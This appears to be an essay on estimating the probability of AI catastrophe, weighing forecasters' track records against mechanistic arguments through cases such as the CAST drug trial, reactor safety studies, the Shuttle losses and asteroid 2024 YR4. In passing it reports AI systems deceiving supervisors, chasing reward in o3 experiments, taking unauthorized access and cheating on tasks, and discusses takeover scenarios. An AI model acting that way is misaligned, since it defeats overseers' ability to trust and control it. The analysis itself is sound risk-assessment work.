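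The years so far without a catastrophe are almost no evidence against most forecasts of harm. Someone who in 2023 gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly, expected a risk of about 0.3% a year. Three years without a catastrophe favour a sceptic's 0.12% chance by 2100 over that 20% by only about 1.01 to 1. Christiano's estimate of the chance of a takeover in the next year, nearer 10% than 1%, is easier to test. If that year passes without a takeover, the result will favour 1% over 10% by 0.99 ÷ 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Ten such years in a row would favour someone who gave 1% every year over someone who gave 10% by about 2.6 to 1.

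Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who exaggerated how close today's AI is to human-level intelligence made its developers more powerful, and that nobody may listen when human-level AI does arrive. So far the public seems to be paying more attention to warnings about AI. When Jacob Coxon posted one in September 2026, it got more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). A similar post by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. Views don't measure belief, though, and readers may have been reacting to what AI could do by 2026.

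### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, and by 2022 he was writing as if extinction were virtually certain. Garfinkel wanted readers to stop giving Yudkowsky's estimate extra weight just because it was his. He cited the two failed forecasts from around 2000 and Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. In that debate, Yudkowsky imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", a program that a small team would write after a few deep insights and that would then rewrite itself. He thought it at least plausible that such a system could multiply economic output by 10²⁰ in little more than a week.

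The AI systems developers have built needed enormous amounts of computing power and data. Hanson had argued that Yudkowsky underrated both, so the record since 2008 favours Hanson on this point, though he did not foresee today's methods either. Garfinkel also thinks Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had large gaps and could not justify the roughly 50% probability he recalls holding then.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. He also noted that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast. The list is therefore much weaker evidence than a count of all Yudkowsky's predictions would be. It is still stronger than a single story about coffee, because Yudkowsky built his work around these beliefs. As Garfinkel understands it, fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of why Yudkowsky founded his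 institute.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought that a mixed record comes with working on a new subject, and that most people with cleaner records had never made a big claim. Much of the effective altruism community had moved towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, which Ngo considered better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. He would correct for the overconfidence and still give Yudkowsky's general outlook a lot of weight.

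Garfinkel answered that being unusually original is different from being unusually reliable about probabilities. His post was about reliability, and he thought it mattered whether the risk is 5% or 99%. Another commenter gave an example. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would have caused extinction saves humanity in only 1 case in 10,000, compared with half of cases if the chance is 50%. Two people who both take AI risk very seriously could therefore disagree completely about whether to fund work on pandemics.

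Both have a point. Yudkowsky's arguments are worth reading because they are original, but his record is a reason not to adopt his probability. Ngo cites the fact that others have come to agree with Yudkowsky, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because people in one community influence each other.

### What a wrong forecast counts against

A forecaster's record matters more when the reader is taking more on trust. Suppose a forecaster has often claimed to be 95% sure of dramatic changes in technology, and only one in five of them happened. A reader who knows nothing else should treat the next "95%" as about 20%. A reader who has examined the argument step by step relies less on the forecaster's word, but should still use the record for any step they could not check.

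A wrong forecast also counts against an argument if both depend on the same assumption. Yudkowsky's basement scenario assumed that a few insights could replace vast amounts of computing power. Its failure so far makes a sudden takeover by one small project less likely and weakens any argument that depends on such a takeover. It has no bearing on the claim, supported by the experiments on o3, that training gives AI systems unintended goals. Hinton's mistake about radiologists gives some reason to doubt his dates, because he expected AI to replace skilled people sooner than it did, but it doesn't affect his point that systems may learn to chase high scores.

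Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the Olympiad result, which suggests that their habit of expecting slow change led them to underestimate AI's abilities. Any part of their low extinction estimates that rests on slow progress should now carry less weight. Their other main argument, that killing almost everyone would be very hard, did not depend on how soon AI would win a gold medal. The tournament's next large batch of questions comes due in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

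## How medicine, engineering and astronomy combine mechanisms with records

Most of the forecasts that could settle the dispute about AI risk cannot be checked yet. In other fields, people have used both a mechanism and a record to judge a danger, and have later learned how accurate their judgments were.

### Drugs for irregular heartbeats

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and leave the survivor with extra, badly timed beats, which sometimes turn into a fatal, chaotic rhythm. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting them to reduce sudden deaths.

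The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour. Researchers randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after confirming that a drug could suppress their extra beats, according to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*. The first half of the mechanism therefore worked in every patient they compared.

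They stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study*. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs suppressed the extra beats but also set off more dangerous rhythms, an effect that the case for prescribing them had left out.

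Records as well as mechanisms had misled doctors before CAST, the trial philosophers often cite to show that doctors should trust statistics over mechanisms. Drug-company data on more than 3,000 patients had given no sign of the danger CAST found, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990). When a heart patient dies suddenly, the disease looks like the cause, so doctors need a comparable group without the drug to see the drug's effect.

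An earlier trial had compared a related drug, lorcainide, with placebo. In 1980, 9 of 49 patients on lorcainide died, while only one patient on placebo did. The investigators put this down to chance, the company dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results were not published until 1993, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. Anyone who counted published trials in the 1980s would have missed the warning. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* cites the philosopher Holman as arguing that CAST shows how industry money distorts evidence but gives no general reason to prefer statistics to mechanisms.

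*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later stretched the result of CAST too far, applying it to many heart conditions that the trial had not covered. To know whether flecainide would also kill a patient with a different condition, a doctor has to ask how it killed the patients in CAST, which is a question about mechanism. Doctors therefore still need to ask how a drug works, but CAST is a reason to test a mechanism against the final outcome, in a fair comparison, even after confirming one of its steps.

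### Does a causal claim need both?

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires both a correlation between the supposed cause and effect and a mechanism that can explain it. Each requirement guards against a weakness in the other. People who carry cigarette lighters get more lung cancer, but no mechanism leads from the lighter to the tumour. The heart drugs had a plausible mechanism, but a second mechanism outweighed it.

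Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, argues that this Russo–Williamson thesis is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which mechanism people need evidence of, or how much evidence they need. It also doesn't clearly distinguish evidence about a mechanism from evidence that comes from studying one directly. She concludes that only the weaker versions of the thesis are true.

CAST gave doctors good reason to stop prescribing the drugs before anyone could explain in detail how they killed, so requiring a full explanation would be too strict. But irregular heartbeats caused most of the deaths, so the trial also supplied some evidence about the mechanism.

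The thesis also covers only when to call a claim established. A doctor who thinks a drug has a 10% chance of being deadly has not established that it is, but already has reason to be careful with it.

### Nuclear reactors

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited the engineer Norman Rasmussen to estimate the chance of a major reactor accident. There had been too few accidents to estimate this by counting them, so his team worked out which combinations of component failures could lead to one. They estimated how often each component would fail, calculated the probability of each combination and added up the results (Nuclear News, 2021).

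Their 1975 study estimated about one core-damage accident, in which the fuel overheats and may melt, per 20,000 reactor-years, with a suggested upper bound of about one per 3,300. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.

By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate, they should have had about 0.8 accidents. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counts eight, including three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about one accident per 1,900 reactor-years, or ten times Rasmussen's rate. Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, gets one per 1,300 reactor-years because he includes some early reactors that Raju leaves out.

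But Rasmussen was studying American reactors, which have had one such accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years. If his rate was right, there was a 17% chance of at least one accident in that time, so the American record hardly refutes him.

Some newer estimates, however, conflict with the accident record. Indian officials put the rate for the reactors at Kudankulam at 1 in 10 million. Raju calculates that the worldwide record rules out a rate that low with near certainty, even if the three Fukushima accidents count as one. Because the accidents happened in older designs, they don't reveal the true risk of the new ones, but they are a strong reason to distrust the method that produced such a small number.

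The method can wrongly treat failures as independent when they have a common cause. In 1966 General Electric estimated the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million a year, reasoning that three subsystems would have to fail and that each failed once in 100 years. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators.

Analysts can also overlook the record for a single step. Lévêque reports that a Japanese institute's model put the annual chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 near Fukushima at less than 1 in 50,000. Historians have identified six large earthquakes on that coast since 869, or about one every 200 years, and all six were probably above magnitude 8.

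#### Updating the calculation

Analysts can combine a calculated rate with the accidents that followed by treating the calculation as if it were extra experience. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, turned Rasmussen's upper bound into one imaginary accident in 3,500 reactor-years. They then added the real record, which by their count was ten accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, with Fukushima counted once:

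(1 + 10) ÷ (3,500 + 15,000) ≈ 1 in 1,700.

The imaginary experience is small, so the answer depends mostly on the real accidents. Rasmussen's central estimate, entered as one imaginary accident in 20,000 reactor-years, would have given an answer of about 1 in 3,200 instead. Someone has to decide how many years of experience a calculation is worth, because that number can't be derived from the accident record.

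The answer also depends on whether old accidents are relevant to today's reactors. *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2013) compared four methods of estimating the accident rate.

| Method | Rate before Fukushima | Rate after Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all reactor-years alike | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Do the same, but add a calculated rate from 1990 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 |
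| Assume that safety changes steadily over time | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| Give recent years more weight | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 510 |

The four estimates made after Fukushima differ by a factor of about 60, although they all use the same ten accidents. Most of those accidents happened in the early decades of nuclear power, so a forecaster who assumes steady improvement estimates a low accident rate. A forecaster who gives recent years more weight raises the estimate sharply because of Fukushima.

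American regulators prefer to calculate the risk separately for each plant. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) objects that a worldwide average treats all reactors as interchangeable. Calculated rates for 61 American reactors range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000. Apostolakis, a former nuclear regulator, makes the same point about American presidents. Assassins killed four presidents in 211 years, or 1.9% a year, but this is not the risk a modern president faces.

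Siu and colleagues still find the worldwide count somewhat useful because a large gap between it and the calculations should prompt analysts to re-examine their models. They also note that the assumption of interchangeability works fairly well for individual components. Pumps and valves fail often enough to give a useful record, but whole reactors rarely do. This suggests that engineers can use records for the parts, a model to combine them, and the record of whole reactors to check whether the model has missed something.

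Lévêque criticises people on both sides of the nuclear debate for using only one kind of evidence. Some defenders of nuclear power stick to their calculations whatever happens. Two French critics looked only at past accidents and announced that the chance of a major accident in Europe within 30 years was over 100%. They had confused the expected number of accidents, 1.29, with a probability. Even on their own data, the probability was 72%.

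### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the high figures coming from working engineers and the low ones from management. He pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that if management had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

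A safety officer studied the record of solid-fuel rockets like the Shuttle's boosters and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman acknowledged that many of the failures were early flights of new designs. He thought great care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not as low as 1 in 1,000. NASA officials set the record aside because those rockets had carried no crew. They said that with people on board, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

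The officials did rely on the Shuttle's own record. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters' joints, and each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. When the erosion reached a third of the way through a seal, they said there was a safety factor of three, because a seal in a test had failed only after a cut three times as deep. Feynman replied that engineers had not designed the seals to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

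The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight. The chance of this was 79% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and almost 100% if it was 1 in 100,000, as management claimed. The successes therefore favoured management's figure by only about 1.3 to 1. The eroded seals were much more informative, for the same reason that burst tyres were more informative than Concorde's clean record before its crash.

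NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, before retiring the fleet in 2011. Exactly two losses are about 260,000 times more likely if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 than if it is 1 in 100,000, as management estimated. This calculation assumes that every flight was equally risky, and NASA redesigned the joints after Challenger, but no reasonable adjustment for that would make management's estimate plausible.

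Columbia, the second Shuttle to be lost, broke up in 2003 because a piece of foam from its external fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Feynman had noted that nobody had studied the tank as closely as the boosters and engines. Unlike a list of known faults, an estimate based on how often rockets fail can allow for dangers that nobody has identified. But a run of successes is good evidence of safety only if it is long enough to reveal a risk of the size in question and the equipment has behaved as its designers expected.

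### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a local area, and it had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. According to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *Chance of asteroid hitting Earth is practically zero* (2025), NASA's estimate of that chance rose from 1.2% to 2.3%, then to 2.6%, and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025. It fell to 1.5% the next day, then to 0.28%, and to 0.005% by 23 February.

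NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the peak was the highest probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of this size or larger. But the European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains that such a rise and fall is normal.

If the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a line 100 Earths long, with the Earth somewhere on it, and every position is equally likely, the chance of a collision is 1%. Better measurements might shorten the line to 32 Earths. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. Further measurements shorten the line again, and the Earth is probably no longer on it.

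A NASA scientist told The Washington Times (2025), "I knew this was likely to go away as we collected more data". That expectation was consistent with the 3.1% estimate, which meant a 97% chance that the asteroid would miss. The warning was also not a failed prediction. If astronomers gave 20 asteroids a 3% chance of impact each, there would be a 54% chance that all 20 would miss.

Earlier asteroid alerts that came to nothing were not a good reason to dismiss the alert in February 2025, because they concerned other asteroids on other paths. Gravity determines where an asteroid will go, so once astronomers have measured its orbit well, earlier false alarms tell us nothing more about its path. Past alerts are still useful for checking whether astronomers' probabilities are accurate in general.

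The asteroid also had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon when it faded from view in 2025. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled out an impact, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports. Astronomers had reduced their uncertainty about its path near the Moon more than 30-fold.

### How far the likeness to AI goes

Developers can see that safety training reduces an AI's bad behaviour in tests, just as doctors could see the extra beats disappear when patients took the heart drugs, but neither result shows what happens when lives are at stake. Similarly, an experiment in which a model breaks its promises supports an early step in the argument for AI risk, but CAST shows why we shouldn't assume that the later steps follow. The CAST researchers could compare deaths between patients given the drugs and patients given a placebo, whereas nobody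 can run a controlled trial of advanced AI's effects on a whole civilisation.

Under the Russo–Williamson thesis, the claim that advanced AI causes existential catastrophe could hardly count as established before such a catastrophe happened. Carlsmith estimated a probability and did not claim to have established his conclusion, so this is not an objection to his argument.

Reactor studies are the closest match to Carlsmith's method. Either kind of estimate can be too low if it overlooks a route to disaster or a shared cause of several failures. But Rasmussen's team had operating data on many components, while Carlsmith estimated most of his steps by judgement. The forum post *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study* examined a claim that Rasmussen had correctly predicted details of the Three Mile Island accident, and concluded that his study had little relevance to whether we can know what to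 do about AI.

AI companies could repeat the Shuttle managers' mistake. If a model gains unauthorized access and no harm follows, its developer may come to treat this as normal. But the warning signs are harder to interpret in AI. Engineers knew that hot gas escaping through a booster joint could destroy a Shuttle, whereas people still disagree about whether an AI system that cheats on a task is at all likely to try to disempower humanity.

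With asteroids, as with AI, people have to take a small chance of great harm seriously even though most such warnings will be false alarms. But astronomers agree on the laws of motion and can keep measuring an asteroid's path. At their peak, the estimates of the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth were 3.1% from NASA and 2.8% from ESA. The two groups in the 2023 project still had estimates of AI risk that differed by a factor of more than 100 after their debate, and no theory of AI lets either group show that the other has miscalculated.

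AI risk differs from these cases most in its lack of repeated trials. CAST had 1,498 patients taking the two drugs or placebo, the world's reactors have together run for thousands of years, and the Shuttle flew 135 times. An impact by 2024 YR4 would have been a single event, but astronomers have tested the laws behind their forecast on many other objects. If AI systems permanently disempowered humanity, nobody could use the result to correct the next estimate.

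For the earlier steps, however, developers can run a model through the same test thousands of times and measure how often it deceives its supervisors or gains unauthorized access. With enough varied tests, they may learn failure rates for these steps, much as engineers do for pumps and valves. They cannot do this for Carlsmith's fifth premise, because nobody can test how the whole world would respond to AI systems taking control.

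## Combining both kinds of evidence in one estimate

Measuring how often a model deceives its supervisors gives a rate for one step in the mechanistic argument, but not the probability of an existential catastrophe. Estimating that probability requires combining mechanistic evidence with the track record. People could average two estimates, update a prior by a likelihood ratio, or allow for the chance that the mechanistic argument is wrong. Each method depends heavily on a number that people tend to choose by intuition.

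### Averaging two estimates

The blogger Liam Robins, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), went through a list of claims that contradict the case for doom, such as that AI will never be a physical threat. He estimated how likely each was to be true and arrived at a 42.22% chance of doom, which he called his inside view. But the median superforecaster in a 2026 survey had given AI only a 0.88% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050. Robins gave the superforecasters 60% of the weight:

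0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

He admits that the 60% weight is "largely arbitrary". A year earlier he had given the superforecasters a weight of 80%, which would have made the answer 9%. He also mentions that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the log odds with his 60% weight gives about 5%.

In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a book editor combines a hunch about sales with an average, and the weight on the hunch depends on the editor's measured ability to pick the better seller 80% of the time. Nobody has measured how well anyone predicts AI catastrophes. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo criticises forecasters who combine inside and outside views with weights chosen by intuition. He says Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied superforecasters, does not advise this.

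Even with good weights, an average doesn't account for the evidence behind each estimate. Suppose two doctors each start from even odds that a patient has a disease. They run different, independent tests, and each result on its own makes the disease 90% likely. Together the tests give odds of 81 to 1, or about 99%, but the average of the doctors' estimates is 90%. If both doctors had used the same test result, 90% would have been correct.

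Anyone combining estimates therefore needs to know whether each one already includes other people's opinions. The forum post *In defence of epistemic modesty* recommends reporting two figures, one "by my lights" and one that takes everyone else's views into account. Robins did this, but the superforecasters' median is a single figure. If some superforecasters had already raised their estimates because experts were worried, averaging the median with a worried person's estimate counts some of that worry twice.

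### Updating on the argument

Bayes' rule replaces the weight with the question of how much more likely this evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. That question has an answer, at least in principle. The figures in the example below are only illustrations.

A reader uses the outcome record to set a prior of 1% for an AI catastrophe, roughly what the rule of succession gives after a hundred major inventions that caused no catastrophe. According to *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, many competitive forecasters start with historical cases like this because most stories about the future are too specific to be probable. The reader then learns of a mechanistic argument for catastrophe that has survived expert criticism. The reader puts the chance that such an argument would exist if a catastrophe were coming at 0.9 rather than 1, because some disasters surprise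 everyone. To update the prior, the reader also needs the chance that such an argument would exist if AI were safe.

| Chance of such an argument if AI is safe | Likelihood ratio | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 18 | 15% |

The middle row can be illustrated with 1,000 hypothetical technologies, 10 of which will cause a catastrophe. Nine of those 10 attract an argument that survives criticism, and so do 297 of the 990 safe ones. Of the 306 technologies with such an argument, 9 will cause a catastrophe, which is 2.9%.

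The warning record is evidence about the first column. The figure belongs near the top of the table if the reasoning behind past scares was usually as sound as Landau-Taylor thinks, and near the bottom if experts found serious flaws in most past alarms as soon as they examined them. Researchers could settle much of this by counting how many failed warnings rested on an argument that experts at the time could not fault.

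The right figure also depends on who is judging. In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander describes reading a book of pseudohistory that seemed obviously correct, then rebuttals that seemed just as obviously correct, and then rebuttals to the rebuttals. He concluded that false arguments about ancient history persuade him as easily as true ones. His likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and he should keep his prior. A historian who can spot the mistakes can reasonably update on an argument that survives scrutiny. Similarly, an AI researcher might reasonably raise their estimate from 1% to 15% after studying an argument that should barely change a newcomer's.

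A newcomer can ask whether experts have found a flaw in the argument, but the experts disagree about that too. Anyone who raises their estimate because the argument survived must be willing to lower it if the argument is refuted. With the middle row's figures, a refutation would have a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or 1 to 7, and would reduce the 1% estimate to 0.14%.

#### A calculation that went wrong

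Robins had tried to use Bayes' rule a year before his 17.42% estimate, in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025). He started with 30.63%, his estimate from the mechanistic argument, and multiplied it by three "Bayes factors": 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was low, and 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried.

Robins could start from the mechanism because the order doesn't matter. But he multiplied the probability by his likelihood ratios, when he should have multiplied the odds. Multiplying the odds gives 3.8%. The error is small because his ratios were all below 1. A ratio of 4 would have given him an impossible 123% chance of doom.

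His factors also overlap. Superforecasters know that predictions of doom have failed, which is one reason their estimates are low. If the 0.2 already includes everything in the 0.75, Robins should drop the 0.75, and the answer becomes 5%. Given his other choices, the right answer is between 3.8% and 5%. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), which is about using language models to combine reports, describes the same dilemma. Treating reports with a shared source of error as independent overstates the evidence, but counting them only once discards what each one adds.

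A commenter noticed that the three factors capped the result at 9%, whatever Robins thought about the mechanism, and suspected he would have chosen different factors if his analysis had reached a different result. Robins wrote that before he began, he had believed the answer was between 1% and 5%. In 2026 he called the method "completely wrong" and dropped two of the three factors, which explains most of the rise in his estimate.

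He dropped the factor for failed predictions partly because most past prophets of doom were cranks, while leading scientists are warning about AI. He thinks the right reference class is warnings of extinction from leading experts in the technology concerned, and that the only others in it are about nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to weaken the factor, but not to remove it. Paul Ehrlich was a professor of biology when he predicted mass famine, so experts' warnings of catastrophe have failed too, even if those warnings were not about extinction.

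### Using each record once

The outcome record and the warning record partly describe the same events. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that none of 100 major technologies caused a catastrophe, that 20 of them attracted a warning of catastrophe, and that 5 of those warnings rested on an argument that survived expert criticism.

A reader can start from the outcome record, which gives odds of 1 to 99 that AI is unsafe. Five of the hundred safe technologies attracted a surviving argument, so the chance of one is 0.05 if AI is safe, compared with 0.9 if it is unsafe. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18, which raises the odds to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%.

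The same reader could start from the warning record instead. Twenty false warnings out of 20 give a prior of about 4.5%, or odds of 1 to 21. Every case in this class came with a warning, so the existence of a warning about AI adds no further evidence. The new evidence is that its argument survived, which was true of only 5 of the 20 false warnings, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6, which again gives a probability of about 15%.

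The two routes agree because the 18 is the product of two factors. If every catastrophic technology attracts a warning but only a fifth of safe ones do, the existence of a warning multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 5. The quality of the argument multiplies them by another 3.6. A prior taken from the warning record already includes the factor of 5, so it should be multiplied only by 3.6.

A worried reader double counts by starting from the warning record's 4.5% and then multiplying the odds by the full 18, which gives 46%. A sceptic makes the same mistake by starting from 1%, because no technology has ended civilisation, and then dividing by 20, because 19 out of 20 such warnings are false, which gives 0.05%. But those warnings count as false because the technologies didn't end civilisation, and the 1% already takes that into account.

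The prior and the likelihood ratio also have to describe the same class of technologies. Only 20 of these hundred technologies attracted any warning, so a sceptic can't put the chance of a surviving argument about a safe one at 0.8. The sceptic might reply that AI should be compared with technologies as powerful as it is, nearly all of which frightened clever people. That is reasonable, but the prior then has to come from that smaller class too. If it contains ten technologies, all of them safe, the rule of succession gives a prior of 1 in 12, or 8%, and a likelihood ratio of 1.1 raises it to 9%. Narrowing the class weakens the argument but raises the prior, so the sceptic's estimate is now higher than the 1% they started from.

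### When a step in the mechanism happens

The reader who reached 2.9%, or odds of 3 to 99, then learns that testers have seen AI systems take access nobody gave them, as the mechanistic argument predicts. Testers might see this even if no catastrophe is coming, since developers might catch such systems in time. If the chance of seeing it is 0.9 with a catastrophe coming and 0.45 without one, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the estimate rises to 5.7%. If the chance without a catastrophe were 0.75, the estimate would rise only to 3.5%, because both sides would have expected the observation.

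Observing later steps can change the estimate far more. Suppose AI systems go on gaining money and computing power after several rounds of recalls and new laws. If the chance of this is 0.9 when a catastrophe is coming and 0.01 when it isn't, the reader whose estimate was 5.7% should raise it to 85%.

People tend to exaggerate how strongly their theory predicted a result they already know, and *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) explains that this can happen when they fit the theory to old evidence. If an honest forecast from the theory would have been 0.5 and not 0.9, seeing a system take unauthorised access should have raised the 2.9% only to 3.3%. Dated predictions are valuable because they record the forecast before the result is known. The paper rejects some philosophers' view that evidence loses all its force once people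 know it. To weigh a known result, the reader has to estimate how likely it would have seemed to someone who hadn't heard it.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends using Bayesian methods to update expert estimates as new test results come in. It warns, though, that forecasters may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure.

Sometimes it isn't obvious which way an event should move the estimate. Over the year to August 2026, Robins saw AI systems do things that they admitted were wrong, and lowered his probability that intelligence brings moral goodness from 30% to 15%. But several incidents had alarmed developers and officials without causing a catastrophe, so he raised his probability that people would stop a rogue AI in time, from 20% to 30%.

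The forum post *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* argues that this problem is fundamental. When an AI finds many security holes, two people with different theories can revise their estimates in opposite directions. Another year without a catastrophe fits a theory of doom as well as a theory of safety, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1 and the prior determines the estimate. A commenter replied that plenty of evidence about algorithms, economics and politics bears on the question.

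The post is right about quiet years, but it goes too far if it means that no current evidence can help. OpenAI's o3 model could have ignored its grader in the reward-seeking experiment, which would have counted against the mechanistic argument. The post sensibly proposes that the two sides agree on early signs to watch for and what each would mean.

#### Predictable changes of mind

A forecaster can expect to become more worried without having made a mistake. Suppose the 2.9% depends entirely on developers building a certain kind of AI, which is 80% likely. If they build it, the estimate rises to 3.7%, and if they never do, it falls to zero. The forecaster therefore has an 80% chance of becoming slightly more worried. After the release of GPT-4, Carlsmith noticed that seeing things he had expected still frightened him. He thought a small, foreseeable rise in worry could be reasonable, within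 limits. In this example, building the AI can't justify raising the estimate by more than a quarter.

#### When the record stops mattering

Knowing the details of a case makes the track record redundant, or "screens it off", only if the track record matters solely because of what it suggests about those details. Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* gives the example of a sprinkler that runs for part of the night and makes the pavement slippery. If you can see the sprinkler running, knowing that it is night doesn't help you judge whether the pavement is slippery. The time would still matter if dew also made the pavement slippery at night.

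Past failed predictions are a reason to doubt that the steps in the argument for AI risk will happen. Once people have seen a step happen, those failures no longer count against it, but they still count against the steps that nobody has seen.

Strong evidence doesn't necessarily make the track record irrelevant. The reader who reached 85% started from a prior of 1%. Someone who started from 0.1% and accepted the same likelihood ratios would reach 35%, so the prior still makes a large difference. The record would stop mattering only if people knew how likely the remaining steps were, as astronomers do once they have measured an asteroid's orbit well. If everyone knew that a certain situation leads to catastrophe 90% of the time, both readers should say 90%.

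Yudkowsky accepts that an argument never fully screens off expertise, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence the argument leaves out. Hanson added in the comments that published arguments are often only a small part of what convinced their authors.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

A report might conclude that the chance of some disaster is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Then:

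P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is unsound, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is unsound. The second half of the formula then adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times the report's figure.

Serious mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals got as much scrutiny as the best ones. They divide mistakes into mistakes of theory, model and calculation. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. The designers understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

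#### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and his colleagues applied the formula to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. The collider's official safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), found "no conceivable danger". It drew much of its support from *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008), which gives a series of arguments, each covering the case where the previous one fails. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would long ago have trapped the ones that cosmic rays produce. If they were stable and uncharged, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

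Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each layer matters only if the ones before it fail, but they asked how sure anyone could be of the whole argument. Destroying the Earth would have killed its 6.5 billion people at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw in the argument was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low, and concluded that the safety report "should not be the final word".

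When Ord presented this work, Michelangelo Mangano of CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, objected furiously. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, he said anyone could attach Ord's 1 in 1,000 risk of a mistake to any activity. Ord answered that the method is only for experiments that threaten humanity's existence. The paper's better answer is that, although nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil would destroy the world, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

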